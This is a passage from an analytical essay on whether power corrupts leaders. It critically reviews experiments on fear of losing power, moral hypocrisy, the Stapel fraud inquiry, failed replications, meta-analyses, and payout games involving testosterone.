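*Fear of losing power corrupts those who wield it* (Wisse, Rus and colleagues, 2019) examines leaders' fear of losing their position. The title comes from the Burmese politician Aung San Suu Kyi, who blamed corruption on fear rather than on power itself. The first survey paired 159 Dutch supervisors with one subordinate each. Supervisors rated how much they agreed, for example, that some of their subordinates were after their position. Subordinates rated how often the supervisor behaved self-servingly, for example by taking credit for their work. More fearful supervisors were rated as more self-serving, with a correlation of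 .28 in this survey and .41 in a second survey of 56 teams. In both surveys the link was stronger in competitive workplaces, which reward only the most successful people. Few supervisors seem to have been very self-serving, since the average ratings were 1.30 and 1.54 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 5 ("very often").

The surveys can't show whether the fear came first. A supervisor who steals credit gives his subordinates good reason to undermine him, so he may fear them because of what he has done. To test whether fear leads to self-serving behavior, Wisse and colleagues asked 387 American supervisors to imagine running a marketing team. In one version, the team backed the supervisor enthusiastically. In the other, employees were neglecting their assignments, sabotaging the supervisor and trying to take the supervisor's position. Supervisors with the hostile team rated themselves more likely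 to behave self-servingly, averaging 2.75 compared with 2.34. When the imagined company was not competitive, the difference was not significant.

In the hostile version, the sabotage insulted the supervisor as well as putting their job at risk. Wisse and colleagues propose that supervisors wanted to profit from their position while they still had it, but some may instead have wanted to get even. In an experiment they cite, by Georgesen and Harris (2006), leaders awarded themselves more money at a subordinate's expense when their power was under threat and they had a low opinion of the subordinate, so dislike may have mattered as well as fear.

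### Reconciling the findings

The two sets of results conflict only if undeserved, unrespected and insecure power are the same thing. They often occur together outside the laboratory, but the experiments in which leaders restrained themselves mostly separated them. A student recalling an old position could not lose it, and the low-scoring leaders made a single decision about a fund with no risk of dismissal. They had only their own doubts to deal with. Nothing suggests that the fearful supervisors or the leaders without status, who had to deal with other people, thought they were undeserving.

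A leader who privately doubts that she deserves her power may feel less free to take things, whereas a leader who is disrespected has a grievance, and one who might be dismissed has a reason to take what she can now. Wisse and colleagues blur this distinction when they cite the greed of appointed leaders as evidence about the threat of losing power. They reason that less legitimate leaders are easier to remove, but nobody threatened to remove the appointed leaders in De Cremer and van Dijk's experiments.

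Fast and Chen's experiment is the hardest to fit into this account. Their bosses and the low-scoring student leaders both had reason to feel incompetent, yet the bosses reported more aggression while the students took less money. The two studies measured different behaviors, which may explain the difference. A leader who thinks she is doing a poor job can reasonably conclude that she has earned less, but bullying someone has nothing to do with a fair share and may make her feel less inadequate. The same insecure manager could therefore book the cheaper hotel and also shout at her staff. It may also matter that the bosses had real jobs to lose, while the students were leaders for only a few minutes. Remembering their incompetence may have made the bosses worry about being found out as well as doubt themselves.

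These differences also bear on why power corrupts. The discretion explanation would predict that leaders take as much as possible before losing their position, since a leader who is about to go has less to fear from later punishment. The effect of self-affirmation suggests that wounded pride may be enough to make people demean others for no obvious gain, without an evolved urge to dominate. The experiment can't rule out such an urge altogether, because an inherited motive could lie dormant until something provokes it.

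A version of the shared-fund task could test the reconciliation properly. The experimenter would privately tell some leaders that they had scored badly, let some leaders learn that their group thought little of them, and allow some groups to vote their leader out after the first round. If the account above is right, leaders with a bad score, a respectful group and a secure position should take the least. Confident leaders whose group thinks little of them and can vote them out should take the most. The experiment should also give leaders a chance to humiliate someone without gaining anything from it, because self-doubt might make leaders take less but humiliate others more.

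If this is correct, the advice to gossip about greedy leaders is risky. Gossip would restrain a leader only if it made her doubt that she deserved her position. If she thought the gossip was false, she would learn only that her staff disliked her and might want her gone.

The same reasoning applies to a usurper who believes in his own right to rule. His power would count as legitimate in the sense used in Experiment 5, which depended on what the power holder believed, even though outsiders would call it illegitimate. He would feel as entitled as any lawful ruler. He would probably also know that many of his subjects despised him, although he might put this down to ignorance or disloyalty, and having taken power from someone else, he would have good reason to fear losing it. He would therefore be exposed to everything that seems to make leaders worse, without the self-doubt that seems to restrain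 them. A usurper who knew he had no claim would be harder to predict, because his conscience would tend to restrain him while his fear would tend to make him behave worse, and these studies don't show which effect is stronger.

Acton wanted historians to judge Elizabeth I as they would any other murderer. Catholics who thought Mary, Queen of Scots, was the rightful queen of England saw Elizabeth as a usurper, and Mary was an obvious replacement for her. If Elizabeth really did ask the gaoler to kill Mary, fear of losing the throne explains it at least as well as a belief that queens may do as they like.

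## How well does the evidence on power and hypocrisy hold up?

Diederik Stapel, the second author of the hypocrisy experiments, was a leading Dutch social psychologist when Tilburg University suspended him as dean in September 2011. Three young researchers working under him had found irregularities in his published data and told the head of their department. Callaway (2011) reports in *Massive Fraud Uncovered in Work by Social Psychologist* that Stapel would agree on a hypothesis and design an experiment with a colleague, then offer to collect the data through contacts at other institutions. Some weeks later he would give the colleague a file of invented results to write up. The invented data showed large effects, had few outliers or missing answers, and rarely contradicted the hypothesis.

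### Who collected the data?

Committees at the three universities where Stapel had worked examined his publications and issued a joint final report, *Flawed science* (Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees, 2012). In a letter to *The Psychologist*, Levelt and his fellow chairs report that 55 of the 137 publications were fraudulent and that there was serious evidence of fraud in another ten. The committees concluded that none of the co-authors had taken part in the fraud.

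Stapel's method depended on his supplying the data, so it matters who collected the data for the hypocrisy article. Its first author, Joris Lammers, had been Stapel's doctoral student. In October 2011, Lammers wrote on his university web page that he had collected the data for every article listed there or personally overseen its collection, and that he was unsure about one article he had left off. The university newspaper compared his list with Stapel's publications and found only one joint article missing, about power and income (*All research done by Stapel under scrutiny*, Univers, 2011). This implies that the hypocrisy article was among those Lammers vouched for.

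Lammers later gave a fuller account, quoted in *Notes on the Psychology of Power*. He wrote that the Levelt committee had cleared all his work on power, and that the one article for which Stapel had misled him was about racism in legal decisions. Lammers had an interest in saying so, but a false claim would have been easy to expose, because the committees' report includes a complete list of the contaminated publications, according to *Levelt* (Univers, 2012). It therefore seems unlikely that Stapel invented these results.

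Research cleared of fraud can still involve bad practice, however. Levelt and his fellow chairs say that most of the publications Stapel co-authored showed some malpractice short of fraud. Researchers had repeatedly designed, analysed or reported studies in ways that favoured their hypothesis. The committees also found a general carelessness about scientific standards, often visible in the published articles.

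### Errors and near misses in the statistics

The hypocrisy article contains visible errors. In an experiment with four groups, the test of whether power changes the gap between judgements of oneself and of others should have degrees of freedom equal to the number of participants minus four, so readers can work out how many people the test included.

| Experiment | Stated participants | Expected degrees of freedom | Reported for the effect of power on the gap | Reported for the gap within each group |
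|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (speeding) | 42 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| 3 (tax) | 88 | 84 | 68 | 84 |
| 4 (stolen bike) | 42 | 38 | 70 | 38 |

The accepted manuscript by Lammers and colleagues has the same figures, so the journal's typesetters did not introduce the errors.

The 70 degrees of freedom reported for Experiment 4 are probably a mistake. The p-value and effect size printed beside them are correct for 38 degrees of freedom but not for 70, and recalculating the test statistic from the experiment's other results gives almost the same value.

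Experiment 3 is harder to explain. The p-value and effect size for the main test do fit 68 degrees of freedom, which means 72 students, but the tests of the separate gaps include all 88. The main test appears to leave out 16 students without explanation. Calculating from the separate gaps gives a test statistic of about 9.7 for the full sample, compared with the published 9.05, so leaving the students out did not make the finding look stronger.

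The pooled analysis has a similar problem. Its tests within the powerful and powerless groups account for all 172 students, but its tests of judgements of others and of oneself would require 178 students if Lammers and colleagues ran them the same way.

These mistakes don't overturn the results, but the small samples are a more serious weakness. Experiments 2 and 4 had ten or eleven students in each group. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is at least about one and a quarter standard deviations, which would be very large for a psychology experiment. Results from studies this small can be significant only if the estimated effects are large, so the significant estimates tend to be larger than the true effects.

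Psychologists sometimes use a method called z-curve to estimate how often a literature's significant results would be significant again if the studies were repeated exactly. It converts the p-values into z-scores, which measure how many standard errors each result is from zero. Five experiments are far too few for z-curve, but a simpler calculation gives a rough idea. If the true effect is exactly as large as the estimate, a result with p = .03 will be significant again in about 58% of exact repetitions, and one with p = .06 will be significant in slightly less than half.

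On that assumption, repetitions of the five tests of whether power changes the gap would succeed about 70% of the time on average, compared with only about 54% for the four tests of whether powerful students favour themselves, in Experiments 2 to 5. Both figures are optimistic because the published estimates are probably too high. The article has better evidence that the powerful differ from the powerless than that the powerful are hypocritical.

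The p-values in those four tests (.02, .03, .06 and .06, counting only deserved power in Experiment 5) are also oddly close together. The z-scores of independent experiments should vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1, but these have a standard deviation of about 0.2. Four independent z-scores would be that close less than 2% of the time. Researchers can cause such bunching by collecting data until a result approaches .05, or by leaving out experiments that failed. It could also be luck, since anyone who looks through enough p-values will find a pattern in some of them.

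### What replications have found

No independent team appears to have published a direct replication of the hypocrisy experiments. The closest study is *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* (Lammers, Dubois and colleagues, 2017), which involved two of the original researchers and reused the question about speeding when late for an appointment. A hundred Americans recruited online wrote about having or lacking power, then rated how acceptable it would be for them to speed. Those who had recalled having power gave ratings 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .28).

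In 2010 the corresponding difference was 0.40 points on a nine-point scale. Both experiments therefore found a small difference, about 5% of the scale's range, that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. But the later participants did not rate anyone else's speeding, so nobody has retested harshness towards others, the larger of the two effects in the original experiments.

A good replication would ask participants about both themselves and others and include a neutral group. It would also need about 70 people in each group, instead of 22, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the one in Experiment 3.

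Replications of closely related studies have mostly been disappointing. Lammers and colleagues took their measure of hypocrisy from Valdesolo and DeSteno, who reported in 2007 that people also forgive members of their own group more readily than outsiders. Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel (2024), in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"*, tested this with 610 Americans in artificial groups and 606 Democrats and Republicans. They did not reproduce the original findings, though they found some favouritism in the artificial groups and some hostility between the political ones. This casts doubt on group-based hypocrisy, but it is weaker evidence on whether people judge themselves more leniently than others, which is the comparison that matters for power.

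Mayiwar and Lai (2019), in *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"*, come closer, because they repeated a 2009 experiment by Lammers, Janka Stoker and Stapel. The original, with 113 participants, separated two kinds of power, influence over others and freedom from their influence, and found that both made people more inclined to pursue what they wanted. Mayiwar and Lai, with 295 participants, did not find that effect. They partly reproduced another finding, that people with influence over others stereotyped less than people with personal freedom, but neither group differed significantly from a control group, and the effects were considerably smaller than in the original. The failure to replicate the first effect matters because Lammers and colleagues use the same tendency to pursue rewards to explain why powerful people are lenient with themselves.

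An influential 2006 article by Galinsky and others claimed that power makes people worse at taking someone else's perspective, which might help to explain harsh judgements of others. Many Labs 3, a project in which many laboratories repeated the same studies, found no evidence that power has this effect. *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists that attempt as a failure and includes no other attempts.

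These studies are a reason to expect a new test to find a smaller effect than the original did, or no effect, though none of them shows that power doesn't affect hypocrisy.

### Do recall primes need an easy memory?

Lammers, Dubois and colleagues argue that some attempts to reproduce the effects of power fail because writing about past power makes people feel powerful only if the memory comes easily. People who struggle to remember a time when they were in charge may conclude that they aren't powerful. The idea comes from a well-known experiment in which people who had to list twelve examples of their assertiveness rated themselves less assertive than people who had to list six.

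In the speeding experiment, participants rated how easy it had been to remember the episode. For those who found it one standard deviation easier than average, recalling power raised the acceptability of speeding by 1.34 points (p = .002). For those who found it one standard deviation harder, recalling power lowered the acceptability by a nonsignificant 0.70 points. An earlier experiment on how quickly tenants would obey a landlord's request to move out had a similar pattern.

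This is only a partial defence of the method. Most participants in the speeding experiment had no trouble remembering, and their average ease rating was about 5.1 on a seven-point scale, but power had no significant effect at that level. The effect was clear only for people who rated ease at about 6.6. If a recall prime works only on such people, it will fail on many ordinary samples.

The effect of ease was also unexpected because it appeared mainly among people who had recalled lacking power. The published coefficients imply that each additional standard deviation of ease lowered the acceptability of speeding by 0.90 points in this group, but raised it by only about 0.12 points among those who had recalled having power. People who easily remember being powerless may be powerless more often, and more careful about breaking rules for that reason. Lammers, Dubois and colleagues acknowledge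 that their participants' real positions might explain the pattern. They also measured ease only after the ratings and did not randomly assign it, so its association with the ratings may not be causal.

They therefore ran another experiment in which they controlled the difficulty by asking 202 participants for either two or eight memories of having or lacking power. With two memories, participants who recalled having power felt more confident than those who recalled lacking it, averaging 5.26 and 4.09 on a seven-point scale. With eight, the averages were almost the same (4.76 and 4.62). This is better evidence, but the experiment measured confidence and did not directly test moral judgement.

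The group sizes are another reason for doubt. The two easy groups had 58 people each and the two hard groups had 43 each, a difference that random assignment would produce only occasionally. If some people in the hard groups quit when they saw eight boxes to fill in, those who stayed were no longer comparable with the people in the easy groups.

Lammers, Dubois and colleagues use the same experiment to answer the objection that participants guess the study's purpose and play along. People who wrote about power eight times should have found the purpose most obvious, but they showed the weakest effect. This counts against the simplest version of the objection, although recalling eight memories may also have made people too annoyed to play along.

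Anyone could use this explanation to dismiss a failed replication afterwards by supposing that participants had found the memories hard to recall. To test it on hypocrisy, researchers would have to randomly assign participants to easy or hard recall, predict the result in advance, and ask participants to judge both themselves and others. The explanation also applies to only some of the original evidence, since Experiment 2 used assigned roles and Experiment 4 used a word puzzle rather than memories.

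### What the meta-analyses add

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, which helps when each study is small. Zhang and Wei (2023) combined 132 samples from 95 articles and found that people with more power behaved more unethically, while people with more status behaved less unethically. People with power usually have some status too, so the two effects partly cancel out, and a comparison of senior and junior employees may miss both.

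Zhang and Wei also found that moral cognition, the way people think about right and wrong, partly explained each effect. These indirect effects were stronger where power distance, the acceptance of unequal power, was higher. But all these results concern unethical behaviour, not hypocrisy.

*The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025) is much larger, covering 813 samples and 269,534 participants. It supports Keltner and colleagues' theory, although power was linked more strongly to approach than lack of power was to inhibition.

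The synthesis found that power affects behaviour indirectly, mostly through people's feelings, but the powerful and powerless students in Experiments 2 to 4 on hypocrisy did not differ in mood. Either the hypocrisy came about in some other way, or the mood questions missed the feelings that matter. Even very strong support for the general theory is therefore weak support for the hypocrisy effect.

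Combining studies does not remove a flaw they share. For example, if journals prefer significant results, the average published effect will be too large.

In *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, Zhu, He and Sun (2024) compared 70 published results with 36 unpublished ones, and compared the ways experimenters create power. They measured the effect with Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. A positive g means participants with more power were more helpful, generous or cooperative.

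| Experiments | Number of results | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural power | 29 | −0.10 | −0.35 to 0.15 |
| Recalled or imagined power | 66 | −0.03 | −0.23 to 0.17 |
| Word puzzles and similar primes | 9 | −0.22 | −0.63 to 0.19 |
| Published | 70 | −0.03 | −0.26 to 0.20 |
| Unpublished | 36 | −0.16 | −0.46 to 0.15 |
| Behaviour visible to others | 10 | 0.75 | 0.32 to 1.17 |
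| Behaviour not visible | 13 | −0.37 | −0.76 to 0.02 |

Neither the method nor publication made a significant difference. That agrees with Guinote's view that the methods have similar effects, but only because all the averages are close to zero. Individual results vary widely, and Zhu and colleagues' variance estimates suggest that the true effects have a standard deviation of nearly 0.7 across experiments. Power seems to make people much less generous in some experiments and much more generous in others.

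Visibility accounts for part of the variation. Power made participants considerably more generous when other people could see what they did, and may have made them less generous when nobody could. But the ten results from visible conditions are weaker evidence than they look. All come from Eastern samples, and half also involved appeals to the participants' self-interest, which had a similarly large effect. Two experiments also appear to have been counted twice, once from an unpublished work and once from an article, since their group sizes and percentages of women are identical. There are other signs of carelessness, such as an estimate of −0.88 beside a confidence interval from 0.62 to 1.14.

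If the effect of visibility is real, it contradicts Lammers and colleagues' suggestion that power makes people care less about disapproval. People who didn't care what others thought would have no reason to be more generous in public, but in these experiments an audience affected the powerful more than the powerless.

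## Is it the leader's discretion or the leader's character?

Recall primes, which ask people to remember having power, create only a feeling of it. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) gave students at a Swiss business school real control over what they and others in the room would earn. In the second of two experiments, they also measured the leaders' honesty and hormones beforehand, so the results bear on whether a corrupt manager's successor would behave any better under the same procedures.

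### Paying oneself and one's followers

In Study 1, Bendahan and colleagues randomly picked 162 leaders from 478 students. Each leader made a single anonymous decision about pay, which the followers had to accept. Leaders had either one or three followers, and either three or four options. The fourth option, in the last row of the table, was very selfish. All payouts in the table are in points.

| Option | Leader | One follower | Each of three followers | Total with one follower | Total with three followers |
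|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 220 | 190 | 190 | 410 | 790 |
| Equal split | 210 | 210 | 210 | 420 | 840 |
| Selfish | 270 | 130 | 170 | 400 | 780 |
| Very selfish | 370 | 10 | 130 | 380 | 760 |

The instructions called the first option the default and labelled the others only by number. A hundred points were worth $5.60, so the very selfish option paid a leader $8.40 more than the default. Compared with the default, both selfish options earned the leader 5 points for every 6 that the followers lost in total, so they left the group poorer.

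Bendahan and colleagues count extra followers and extra options as two forms of power. If power is defined more narrowly as control over outcomes that others care about, only extra followers increase a leader's power, while extra options increase the leader's discretion.

Leaders with one follower and three options had a 39% chance of choosing a selfish option. The chance rose to 61% with three followers, to 59% with a fourth option, and to 78% with both. These figures come from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex and session, and the effects of more followers and more options were both significant.

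But having more followers also spread out the harm of the selfish option, which took 60 points from a lone follower and only 20 from each of three. A leader who cared how badly any one person did would find the selfish option easier to choose with three followers, even without feeling more powerful. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that leaders who raid public funds also take little from each citizen. That is a good reason to study diluted harm, but the result could still come from the dilution rather than from controlling more people.

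### A worse leader or a better offer?

The fourth option raises a different doubt, about whether worse behaviour shows a change in character. A manager who would never falsify a £5 taxi receipt might falsify one for £500. If she did, she would have done something worse, but the larger sum may not have changed her.

Bendahan and colleagues have a model in which power does change the leader. The leader starts with an endowment L and chooses how far to go, x. Each unit of x earns the leader an amount l. Each unit beyond what the social norm n allows also brings a psychological cost, c, which depends on the leader's power, p:

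U(x) = L + l·x − c(p)·max(x − n, 0)

Each unit the leader takes beyond the norm is worth l − c(p). If c(p) is larger than l, the leader stops at the norm, and a more selfish option isn't tempting because the added discomfort would outweigh the gain. If c(p) is smaller than l, the leader takes as much as possible. Bendahan and colleagues assume that c falls as power rises. In this model, a fourth option can make a fair leader selfish only by lowering c, which means that the leader minds breaking the norm less than before.

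This conclusion holds only if the discomfort grows in proportion to the amount taken. If breaking the norm instead causes a fixed discomfort K, whatever the size of the violation, the leader breaks it whenever l·(x − n) is greater than K. A leader whose K is 100 points turns down a gain of 50 and accepts a gain of 150, even though her conscience has not changed. On this reading, about 39% of leaders with one follower in Study 1 had a K below 50 points, and another 20% had a K between 50 and 150.

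In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) used the same payouts in euros with 177 student leaders and analysed data from 149 of them. The leaders learned their role and options, then worked through three moral dilemmas before deciding on the pay. The table compares how often leaders in the two experiments chose either selfish option.

| Followers | Options | Swiss experiment | Later experiment |
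|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 39% | 24% |
| 3 | 3 | 61% | 26% |
| 1 | 4 | 59% | 53% |
| 3 | 4 | 78% | 47% |

Having the extra option again made leaders more selfish, but having extra followers did not. The moral dilemmas may have prompted some leaders to behave better than they otherwise would have, which would help to explain why the later figures are lower.

Giurge and colleagues' main analysis is less reliable than these counts. It scores self-interest as 1 for the default, 2 for the equal split, 3 for the selfish option and 4 for the very selfish one. The equal split therefore scores as more self-interested than the default, even though the default pays the leader more, and only leaders with four options could score 4. Counting the leaders who chose selfishly avoids both problems, and gives 25% with three options and 51% with four.

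Most of this increase came from the new, very selfish option, which 22% chose. The share choosing the original selfish option rose only from 25% to 29%. Giurge and colleagues cite this pattern against the idea that an extreme option makes a moderately selfish one look reasonable by comparison. But the totals can't rule that out, because some leaders who would have chosen the selfish option may have chosen the very selfish one instead, while others who would have been fair chose the selfish one.

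The number of options also had a significant effect only when Giurge and colleagues excluded 14 leaders whose sessions were so small that they might have known who their followers were. The researchers suggest that leaders may be less selfish when they can identify their followers, which would connect the experiment to research on accountability.

Extra followers did affect how the leaders reasoned. Each dilemma came with a list of considerations, such as whether a doctor deciding whether to give a fatal overdose should think about the law, and leaders ranked the ones they considered most important. Their score was the percentage of top-ranked considerations that appealed to principles of justice and the common good, rather than to self-interest, approval or rules. Leaders with three followers scored about 6.6 points lower than leaders with one, a difference of half a standard deviation.

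This is hard to interpret, because leaders with three followers did not take more money. Giurge and colleagues report suggestive evidence that extra followers increased selfishness indirectly, by weakening principled reasoning, but that result disappeared when they added more control variables. The number of followers was also not fully random, because it depended on how many students turned up. Students who took part only for money were less likely to have three followers than those who also received course credit.

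### Leaders who had said what was right

Bendahan and colleagues' Study 2 is a better test of whether power changes people, because it followed leaders through fifteen decisions. Before anyone had a role, the students said which option a responsible leader should choose. About 81% named the default, 16% the equal split and 3% the selfish option, and everybody learned these results before the game began.

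All 168 leaders then made five decisions with one follower and three options. Seventy-two of them, chosen at random, gained two more followers for the next five decisions and a fourth, very selfish option for the last five. The other 96 kept one follower and three options throughout. The stakes were high for a laboratory experiment, since leaders earned $59 on average and one earned $98.

Nearly all the leaders had recommended the default or the equal split. Among these, 53% of those who stayed at the lower level of power took a selfish option at least once in the last ten decisions, compared with 81% of those who gained power. These selfish choices are moral hypocrisy in conduct, because they broke the leaders' own stated standards. Rustichini and Villeval's dictators had adjusted their standards to fit what they did, but these leaders could not, because they had stated theirs in advance.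 More than half of the leaders who gained no extra power still broke their own standard, so power increased a hypocrisy that was already common.

By chance, the leaders who later gained power had been slightly more selfish from the start, so it is better to compare how each group changed. The model estimates how likely a leader was to choose selfishly in all five decisions of a stage. For those who gained power, the probability went from 20% to 25% when they got more followers (p = .06), and then to 39% when they got the fourth option (p < .001). For the others, it stayed between 13% and 15%.

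Extra followers had a clear effect in one of the three experiments, a doubtful effect in another and no effect on money in the remaining one. An extra option made leaders more selfish in all three. In Study 2, however, the extra option always came after the extra followers, so the two may have worked together.

The other 96 leaders hardly changed their behaviour over fifteen decisions in a row, even though they had unchecked discretion and nobody could find out who they were. Simply being in charge did not wear down their scruples. The big change came when leaders were offered a much better fourth option, as one would expect if they were willing to act selfishly for a large enough gain. Removing that option again would have been a useful test. Leaders who had only responded to the larger gain should have gone back to their earlier choices, whereas leaders whose conscience had weakened should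 have stayed more selfish than before.

Bendahan and colleagues conclude that honesty did not protect leaders from the corrupting effect of power. Seven weeks before the game, the students completed a personality questionnaire that included an honesty scale. Leaders who scored high on it made fewer selfish decisions in the first stage, but after gaining power they became more selfish at about the same rate as the other leaders.

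That overstates the result a little. Honest leaders still behaved better at the end, though the correlation between honesty and selfish decisions went from −.30 in the first stage to −.22 in the last. The analysis may have missed the worst deterioration among dishonest leaders because it counted selfish and very selfish decisions as the same. A leader who chose selfishly in every round from the start couldn't score any worse later, even by switching to the option that left each follower with almost nothing. Honest leaders had more room to get worse on this measure, so honesty may have offered some protection that the analysis could not detect.

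### Do dominant people end up in charge?

Bendahan and colleagues chose their leaders at random, which companies and electorates rarely do, so their results don't reflect any tendency of ruthless people to seek or win power.

A simple equation shows what different kinds of research can tell us about this. Let P be 1 for someone with power and 0 for someone without it, and let T be a trait such as dominance, measured from the average. Selfish behaviour S is then roughly:

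S = a + b·P + c·T + d·P·T

Here b is the effect of power on a person with an average level of the trait, c is the effect of the trait on people without power, and d is the amount by which the trait strengthens the effect of power. If T₁ is the average level of the trait among managers and T₀ the average among everyone else, a survey that compares the two groups finds a difference of:

b + c·(T₁ − T₀) + d·T₁

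When dominant people rise to the top, T₁ is larger than T₀, so managers look worse even if b and d are both zero. Random appointment makes both averages roughly zero, which leaves only b. An experiment that appoints every leader at random therefore can't show how much corruption outside the laboratory comes from the kind of people who get power.

Psychologists have looked for this kind of selection by measuring trait dominance with a questionnaire. People say, for instance, whether others know it is better to let them have their way. In five studies with 1,366 participants, more dominant people were more dishonest every time, with correlations between .14 and .26. Dishonesty included misreporting dice rolls, exaggerating puzzle scores, breaking Covid-19 rules and making excuses for dishonest behaviour.

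Power had no consistent effect. Employees with authority at work lied more about dice rolls and broke more Covid-19 rules than employees without it. But students randomly assigned to be managers were slightly, though not significantly, less inclined to excuse dishonesty than their assistants. Recalling past power did not affect cheating on the puzzle.

Employees with authority were also more dominant than other employees, by between 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations. When the analysis controlled for dominance, the link between authority and dishonesty was no longer significant. Dominant people's success in getting promoted might explain the dishonesty of the powerful, but this result does not prove it.

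However, the link had shrunk by only about a sixth. The coefficient for authority fell from 0.36 to 0.30 for the dice and from 0.12 to 0.10 for the Covid-19 rules. The link had been only just significant, so a small drop was enough to make it non-significant. The formula above also suggests that selection for dominance can't explain much. If one standard deviation of dominance goes with about 0.2 standard deviations of dishonesty, and managers are 0.35 standard deviations more dominant, c·(T₁ − T₀) is 0.07 standard deviations, which is too small to notice in an office.

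Even this may overestimate selection, because the surveys measured dominance in people who already had their jobs, and years of giving orders could make someone more dominant. But selection may also work through traits that these studies did not consider, such as greed or a willingness to lie in interviews. A better experiment would ask people whether they wanted to lead, then give power at random to some who did and some who didn't. If those who wanted to lead took more for themselves than those who didn't, given the same options, that would be direct evidence that people who seek power are more likely to misuse it.

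### Does power release aims that people already have?

Another possibility is that power has little effect of its own and instead makes people act on whatever they already think or want. Generous people would then become more generous with power, and greedy people greedier. In the equation, b would be close to zero and d would be large.

In two experiments and a survey of an organisation, Rus, van Knippenberg and van Knippenberg (2010), in *Leader power and leader self-serving behavior*, found that the more power leaders had, the more their self-serving behaviour depended on their own beliefs about effective leadership and the less on information about performance. A powerful manager who thinks good leaders put their staff first would presumably do so whatever the quarterly results, and one who thinks leaders should enjoy visible privileges would presumably take them even after a bad year.

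Research on moral identity, or how central being moral is to a person's self-image, supports the same conclusion. According to Bendahan and colleagues, DeCelles and colleagues (2012) found that people with a weak moral identity were more prone to self-interested behaviour when they had power. Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001) had found a similar effect in people who see relationships as exchanges of benefits rather than as a reason to care for someone.

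People already have a moral identity before they take part in a study, so its apparent effect could come from some related trait. Grigorios Lamprinakos, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes two experiments that avoid this problem by shaping participants' thoughts first. Participants listed either positive or negative thoughts about cheating, then recalled having or lacking power. In the first experiment, students said whether they intended to cheat on their partner. In the second, online workers could earn up to $4 by exaggerating how many problems they had solved. Power increased cheating among people who had listed positive thoughts about it and reduced it among those who had listed negative ones.

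If the recall primes worked, these experiments show that power need not push everyone in the same direction. But thoughts written down a few minutes earlier at an experimenter's request are quite different from a manager's aims, which have usually lasted through many changes of mood.

The view that power releases what was already there is hard to reconcile with Bendahan and colleagues' results. If it were right, honest leaders should have stayed fair, or become fairer, when they gained power. Nearly all the leaders had also just said that a responsible leader would not take the selfish option. One could reply that honest people want money too, and that power released that wish instead. But people have many aims, so the view would fit any result if a theorist could choose the relevant aim afterwards. To test it, researchers have to say in advance which aim they expect power to release.

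The difference in methods may explain part of the disagreement. Recalling power changes how people feel without offering them anything new, so their behaviour could depend mainly on what they were already thinking. A fourth payout option offers every leader more money, which most people want. The experiments on whether power releases people's existing aims may therefore measure the effects of feeling powerful, while the payout experiments mostly measure the effects of temptation.

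### Testosterone and the idea of an evolved drive

Bendahan and colleagues found one characteristic that changed the effect of power, the leader's testosterone level, which they measured in saliva three weeks before the game. Gaining power increased selfish decisions more among leaders with high testosterone than among those with low testosterone. On the model's scale, the effect of power was 1.91 for leaders one standard deviation above the average testosterone level and 0.81 for leaders one standard deviation below it.

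The average testosterone level here combines men and women, and the men had more than five times as much as the women. One standard deviation below the average was about 12 picograms per millilitre, and one above was about 132, so the "low" leaders were mostly women and the "high" leaders mostly men. Bendahan and colleagues adjusted for sex and found no significant difference between men and women in the effects of power and testosterone. But sex and testosterone were so closely correlated (.69) that their effects are difficult to separate with 168 leaders.

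Mead, Baumeister and colleagues (2018), in *Power Increases the Socially Toxic Component of Narcissism*, investigated why testosterone might matter. They told all participants that they had the best leadership scores in their group. Some then learned that they would be the boss of a group task, with authority to give instructions, evaluate the others and divide the reward. The rest learned that everyone would have equal control. While waiting for the task, which never took place, 192 participants with usable samples answered questions about narcissism and misusing power. One item was the statement that there is nothing wrong with occasionally taking credit for a subordinate's idea.

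Among people with high testosterone, those who expected to be the boss scored higher on entitlement and exploitation (p = .024) and were more willing to misuse power (p = .008). Among people with low testosterone, expecting to be the boss made no difference to either measure. Power did not make either group feel more superior or more impressed with themselves, which agrees with earlier research. Kipnis (1972) had suspected that power corrupts by inflating self-esteem, but as Mead and colleagues recount, people given control over a group task did not think better of themselves. Wojciszke and Struzynska-Kujalowicz (2007) later found the same.

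The result for entitlement is weaker than it looks, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when the two effects are not reliably different. The direct test of whether testosterone changed the effect of power gave p = .091 for entitlement and p = .039 for misuse of power. Participants only said what they would be willing to do, and nobody took any money. The bosses also did not feel much more powerful than the others, averaging 63 out of 100 compared with 55.

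This finding also differs somewhat from Bendahan and colleagues', because the two studies score hormone levels differently. Mead and colleagues compared each participant with others of the same sex. A woman one standard deviation above the female average had about 51 picograms per millilitre, and a man one standard deviation below the male average had about 46, so their analysis treats her as high and him as low. Bendahan and colleagues reject this way of scoring and would treat the two as almost identical. Which method groups participants correctly depends on whether the absolute amount of the hormone matters or only the level relative to one's own sex.

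These results don't establish an evolved drive to dominate, although testosterone has links to dominance. Neither team gave anybody testosterone. They measured how much people already had, and people with more of it may differ in other ways, including how others have treated them since adolescence. Bendahan and colleagues argue that testosterone levels are stable and partly inherited, so selfish decisions in the game can't have caused them. Even with that explanation ruled out, a third factor that goes with high testosterone could make people more selfish when they gain power.

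Even if a later experiment administered the hormone and found the same effect, we would not know how the hormone produced it. Bendahan and colleagues suggest that it makes people more sensitive to rewards, less sensitive to punishment and worse at sensing what others feel. Someone like that would take more money when more was available, even with no wish to dominate the followers, and the discretion explanation already assumes that leaders want money. The payout game could not show whether leaders would give up money to dominate others, because every choice that hurt the followers also paid the leader.

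Behaviour can also have a biological cause without having an evolutionary purpose. Testosterone affects muscle, bone, sperm production and much else, so its effect on how a business student divides up points could be a by-product of something natural selection favoured for other reasons. In the experiment with real money, leaders with low testosterone also became more selfish when they gained power.

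## Does accountability curb self-serving leaders in experiments?

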